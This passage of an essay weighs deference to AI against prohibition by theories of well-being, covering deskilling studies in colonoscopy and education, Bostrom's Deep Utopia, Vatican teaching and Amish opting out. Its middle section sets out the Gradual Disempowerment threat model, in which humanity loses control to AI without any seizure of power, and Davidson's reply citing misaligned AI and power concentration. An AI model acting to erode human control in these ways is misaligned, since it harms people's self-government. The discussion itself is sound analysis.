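Bostrom and Jones count income and years of life. Money and longer lives help people live well, but someone could have plenty of money and 1,400 healthy years and still find nothing worth doing. Whether deference or prohibition is good for people therefore depends partly on what makes a life go well.

### What each theory counts

In the earlier example, the doctor always follows the software, and her patients recover more often. That is good for them on any theory of flourishing, because health is pleasant, people want it, and most other goods depend on it. The theories differ on whether this deference is good for the doctor.

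If only pleasure counts, a doctor who defers to AI is better off as long as she enjoys her days more, and losing her skill matters only if she misses using it. If satisfied desire counts, the answer depends on what she wanted. If she wanted her patients cured, she gets what she wanted whoever makes the diagnosis, but if she wanted to work out the diagnosis herself, she doesn't, because no machine can do that for her. On desire theories, then, the results of deference count in full only for people who don't mind who produces them, and some people, such as the Go player Lee Sedol, do mind.

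Other philosophers hold that knowledge, skill and running one's own life are good in themselves, even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them. On this view, the doctor loses something when she passes on diagnoses she doesn't understand. The cures are good for her patients, but they don't replace what she has lost.

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment is the usual argument for this last view. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. But they may instead prefer the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, nearly half chose to stay. This preference for the familiar may also explain some of the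 unease about a future in which machines do the work.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

Skill also matters to people who don't value it for its own sake, because someone has to notice when software fails. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which doctors then used on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

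The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

Workload is a better rival explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have only changed their habits. The doctors found about as many advanced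 adenomas per patient as before, so the growths they missed were probably less dangerous.

A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any loss is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

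| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors look less carefully when they expect help and recover when they know they won't get it. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

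Patients could still benefit overall even if the loss is real. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with software and 36.7% without. If a clinic gains those eight percentage points when the software is on and loses six when it is off, it finds more adenomas overall by using the software in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials may have done worse without the software because they had grown used to it. If that accounts for six of the eight points, the true gain is only two, and the threshold rises to 75%. The calculation leaves out whatever the doctor loses by no longer finding the adenomas herself.

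### What students learn when AI does the work

Students have more at stake than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and solve in seconds, with problems that require her to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

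After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. By 2025, this relative time had fallen by 26.9% for college topics, 31.3% for high school topics and 9.0% in middle school. It had not detectably changed in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. On a placement test, students also answered word problems faster than before, but only when unsupervised.

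The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision to randomly assigned questions. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 60% of word problems right would now get about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless many students were getting the answers from AI.

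Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. The study times and test answers come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data fit a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. According to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*, some practised mathematics with a textbook, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, then 17% lower in an exam without AI. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam, so withholding the answers prevented the harm but produced no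 extra learning.

Other students did learn more with AI. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the causal evidence in November 2026 and found only 52 suitable studies among 1,686 papers. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. High school students who studied with an interactive AI tool outscored those who read a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. But other experiments with AI tutors and hints found no benefit.

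The results were worse when AI produced the work. College students who used it to draft essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote the next essay alone. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes a separate Stanford experiment in which Brazilian middle-school students did one creative task with AI and then another without it. Those who relied on AI most did worse on the second task than students who never had it.

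Walker and colleagues report that students often enjoyed studying with AI more than studying without it, even when they learned no more. If flourishing consists of pleasure, that enjoyment is a real benefit, but someone who values understanding would say the students gained nothing important.

This evidence is thin. Only ten of the 52 studies took place in American schools, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), and none shows whether gains last. More enthusiastic summaries are even less reliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 meta-analyses that had all concluded that AI improves learning. He found that all 14 failed basic standards. One had combined a study of primary-school sports lessons with a study of simulations for medical students.

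Together, the studies suggest that people lose skill when they hand over the part of a task they needed to practise. Go professionals study with engines every day and play openings better than ever, but they have to play their games without engines. Losing a skill does not necessarily make a life worse. Few people regret that they can't navigate by the stars, and someone who values skill for its own sake can accept losing one if an equally demanding skill replaces it.

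### Many sensible decisions

If people lose their say in how their society is run, they may find that harder to replace. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI seizes power. They also made this case to machine-learning researchers in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Their argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because these institutions need them. An employer has to treat workers well enough to keep them, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a minister who rejects better advice from AI governs worse, so each has a good reason to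 defer to AI. After enough such decisions, people could still have all their legal rights but no way to enforce them.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it may also influence whether they want to hand over more. Legislators who depend on AI to draft and explain laws will find it harder to reverse the handover. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes something similar on a small scale. By the eighth week of a course, nobody in a team of student programmers could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and simple changes kept breaking the program. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a group can lose control of its own work without deciding to give it up.

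The main reply, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Wages may vanish, but the income would go to the machines' human owners. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI were aligned, they could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to prevent that. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

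He also objects to the assumption that handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might be neither. And because the process would be slow, people would have time to understand it and respond.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that a perfectly loyal personal AI would not save anyone, because ordinary competition would still drive people to hand more over to AI. Defenders of the argument also doubt that the people nominally in charge would keep real power. The King, for instance, decides almost none of the many things British officials do in his name. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of losing power without noticing.

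Davidson's reply is a good reason to doubt that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about flourishing. If a few hundred owners and officials ran everything, nearly everyone else would have lost self-government, however generous the owners were. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could not accept that arrangement, though someone who cares only about pleasure could, as long as the generosity lasted.

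Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the different objection that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Their account includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. People organise against technologies they fear, as American voters did against data centres in 2026, and this makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance also depends on people being needed, since a strike doesn't threaten a company that has no use for the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that human influence will decline, people would have to resist early, while they are still needed.

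### A world that needs no effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if they stayed in charge and AI did everything they wanted.

Losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could still exercise, study and raise children. But Bostrom points out that people do many of these things partly for the results, and advanced technology might offer a shortcut to each. A pill could make people fit, a change to the brain could let them speak French, and a machine might even comfort a crying baby better than its parents can. Once these shortcuts exist, effort starts to look pointless, even in leisure.

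Bostrom answers partly that pleasure matters a great deal and that philosophers dismiss it too readily. People in such a world could also enjoy beauty and understanding, and do some things for their own sake. He thinks purpose is harder to find but not impossible. People can create it by choosing goals that only their own effort can achieve, as a climber does when she refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Other purposes would survive because they involve other people or a tradition. For example, if a family honours its dead by tending their graves in person, a robot can't do it for them.

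John Danaher, who warned about rule by algorithm, had reached a similar conclusion in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argued that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, but that people could still flourish by devoting themselves to games. He relied on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against this because she wants the difficulty. Games demand skill and judgment, and people make friends through them. Danaher thinks it doesn't matter that nothing important depends on who wins.

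Chess and Go give him some support, since people devote their lives to these games long after machines surpassed human players. But today's professionals also play for a living and for fame, so they are a poor test of a world where nobody needs either.

A bigger difficulty is that many people want to be useful. A retired surgeon may love golf and still miss having patients who depend on her. If achievements are more valuable when they help someone, a life of games lacks something her old life had. But she could be useful as a surgeon only because other people were ill, and it would be strange to want them to stay ill for her sake.

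### The Vatican on dignity

In January 2025 two departments of the Catholic Church's Vatican administration published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It teaches that human dignity comes from being created in God's image and doesn't depend on skill or success. On this view, people would keep their full dignity even if a machine outperformed them at everything. The note also teaches that human intelligence goes beyond completing tasks and involves having a body, loving other people and seeking the truth.

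*Antiqua et Nova* rejects some kinds of deference. It says people must remain responsible for decisions that affect others, including decisions about medical treatment, and should not look to AI as a substitute for God. The note welcomes AI as a help to doctors and teachers and doesn't call for a general ban, but it repeats Pope Francis's appeal to prohibit weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control.

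His successor, Leo XIV, made AI a theme of his papacy within days of his election in May 2025. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That November he advised American teenagers to use AI in a way that would leave them still knowing how to think if it disappeared tomorrow. The Turkish students who did worse in their exam are a good example of this concern. In January 2026 he warned against treating AI as an all-knowing friend.

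People who don't believe in God can still accept that a person's worth doesn't depend on being better than a machine. Accepting this helps with the humiliation of being surpassed, but it doesn't settle whether people would flourish, because someone can have dignity and still be bored, ignorant or powerless. The Church teaches that work is part of a good life, so it too has reasons to worry about a world that no longer needs human work.

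### Does prohibition do better?

A ban on superintelligence would protect much of what people who value skill and self-government fear losing. Scientists would still make discoveries that matter, legislators would still have to understand the laws they pass, and institutions would still need people.

The ban would also withhold cures and relief from people who want them. This is an obvious harm if pleasure or satisfied desire is what counts, and a serious one for anyone who values skill and understanding, because dementia destroys both more thoroughly than relying on a chatbot does. A superintelligence that cured dementia would give millions of people back their ability to run their own lives. Curing a disease does end the work of fighting it, but that was no reason for doctors to keep smallpox.

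Another objection is that a ban imposes one view of the good life on everyone. Someone who wants to spend centuries in effortless pleasure may be making a mistake, but it is not obvious that the state should stop her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that governments may restrict adults' freedom only to prevent harm to others, not just for their own good. His principle allows a ban on superintelligence because it might kill everyone, but not because life would lose its purpose. Most campaigners rely on the risk of extinction, so the objection applies mainly to those who want a ban even if superintelligence proves safe.

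They can reasonably reply that permission imposes something too. A scientist who wants to discover things nobody knows can't do so if a machine has already discovered them all, and no private choice will change that. Joseph Raz, whose account of authority supplied the track-record argument for deference, also argued that people are autonomous only if they have enough worthwhile options, and he thought governments should help maintain those options.

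That is a good argument for keeping some roles human, but a weak one for banning the technology. A country could reserve juries, elected offices and some teaching for people and still let AI search for drugs. The losses are also unequal, since a patient who dies for lack of a cure loses every option, while the scientist still has many, including teaching, friendship and Danaher's games. If superintelligence were safe, the patient would have the stronger claim. People worried by Kulveit's argument would need to reserve more than a few ceremonial roles, but they too could do so by forbidding particular uses.

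Mill's objection has less force against school bans, because he exempted children from his principle and every school already decides what they should learn. The ban also ends when the pupil leaves. The evidence from Turkey and Stanford suggests that schools should forbid tools that do pupils' work for them and be more willing to try tools that explain it, though teachers may find this distinction hard to enforce when the same chatbot does both.

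### Opting out

People who dislike both deference and prohibition could live without AI and leave others free to use it. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have long treated some technologies this way. Each congregation decides which devices its members may use, based mainly on how a device would affect families and the community. Many congregations forbid telephones in the home but allow several households to share one in a shed. Members who are forbidden to own cars may still accept rides in other people's.

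The Amish now number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay. Abstaining from a technology is easier together than alone, since neighbours who follow the same rules can work for one another and keep each other company. This partly answers Kissinger and colleagues, who expected people who reject AI to be lonely.

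But Amish life depends on people who live differently. Outsiders buy Amish furniture, staff the hospitals that Amish patients use and defend the country. The Amish also have legal exemptions. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade. A community without AI would probably need similar exemptions, for instance from a rule requiring people to apply for benefits through a chatbot.

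Competition puts people who refuse to use AI at a disadvantage. A translator who doesn't use it can't match the prices of those who do, unless her clients will pay extra for human work. Pupils face the same pressure. Straight Arrow describes research on Chinese secondary schools, where the share of students using AI rose from almost nothing to about 80% in three years. Their homework scores rose by 18%, while their scores in exams without AI fell by 20%. If homework counts towards the final grade, a pupil who does her own may learn more than her classmates and still rank below them. She can't fix this alone, but her school can by grading only supervised work.

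Governments can also make it easier to abstain from using AI without banning anything. European Union law already gives people a limited right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. A broader version could entitle everyone to deal with a human official or bank clerk on request. This would cost money, and the human might make worse decisions, but the people who asked for a human could pay the extra cost and accept the risk themselves.

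No such right can protect people from what others do with AI. An Amish farmer can keep chatbots out of his home, but he still lives under a government that may come to depend on them.
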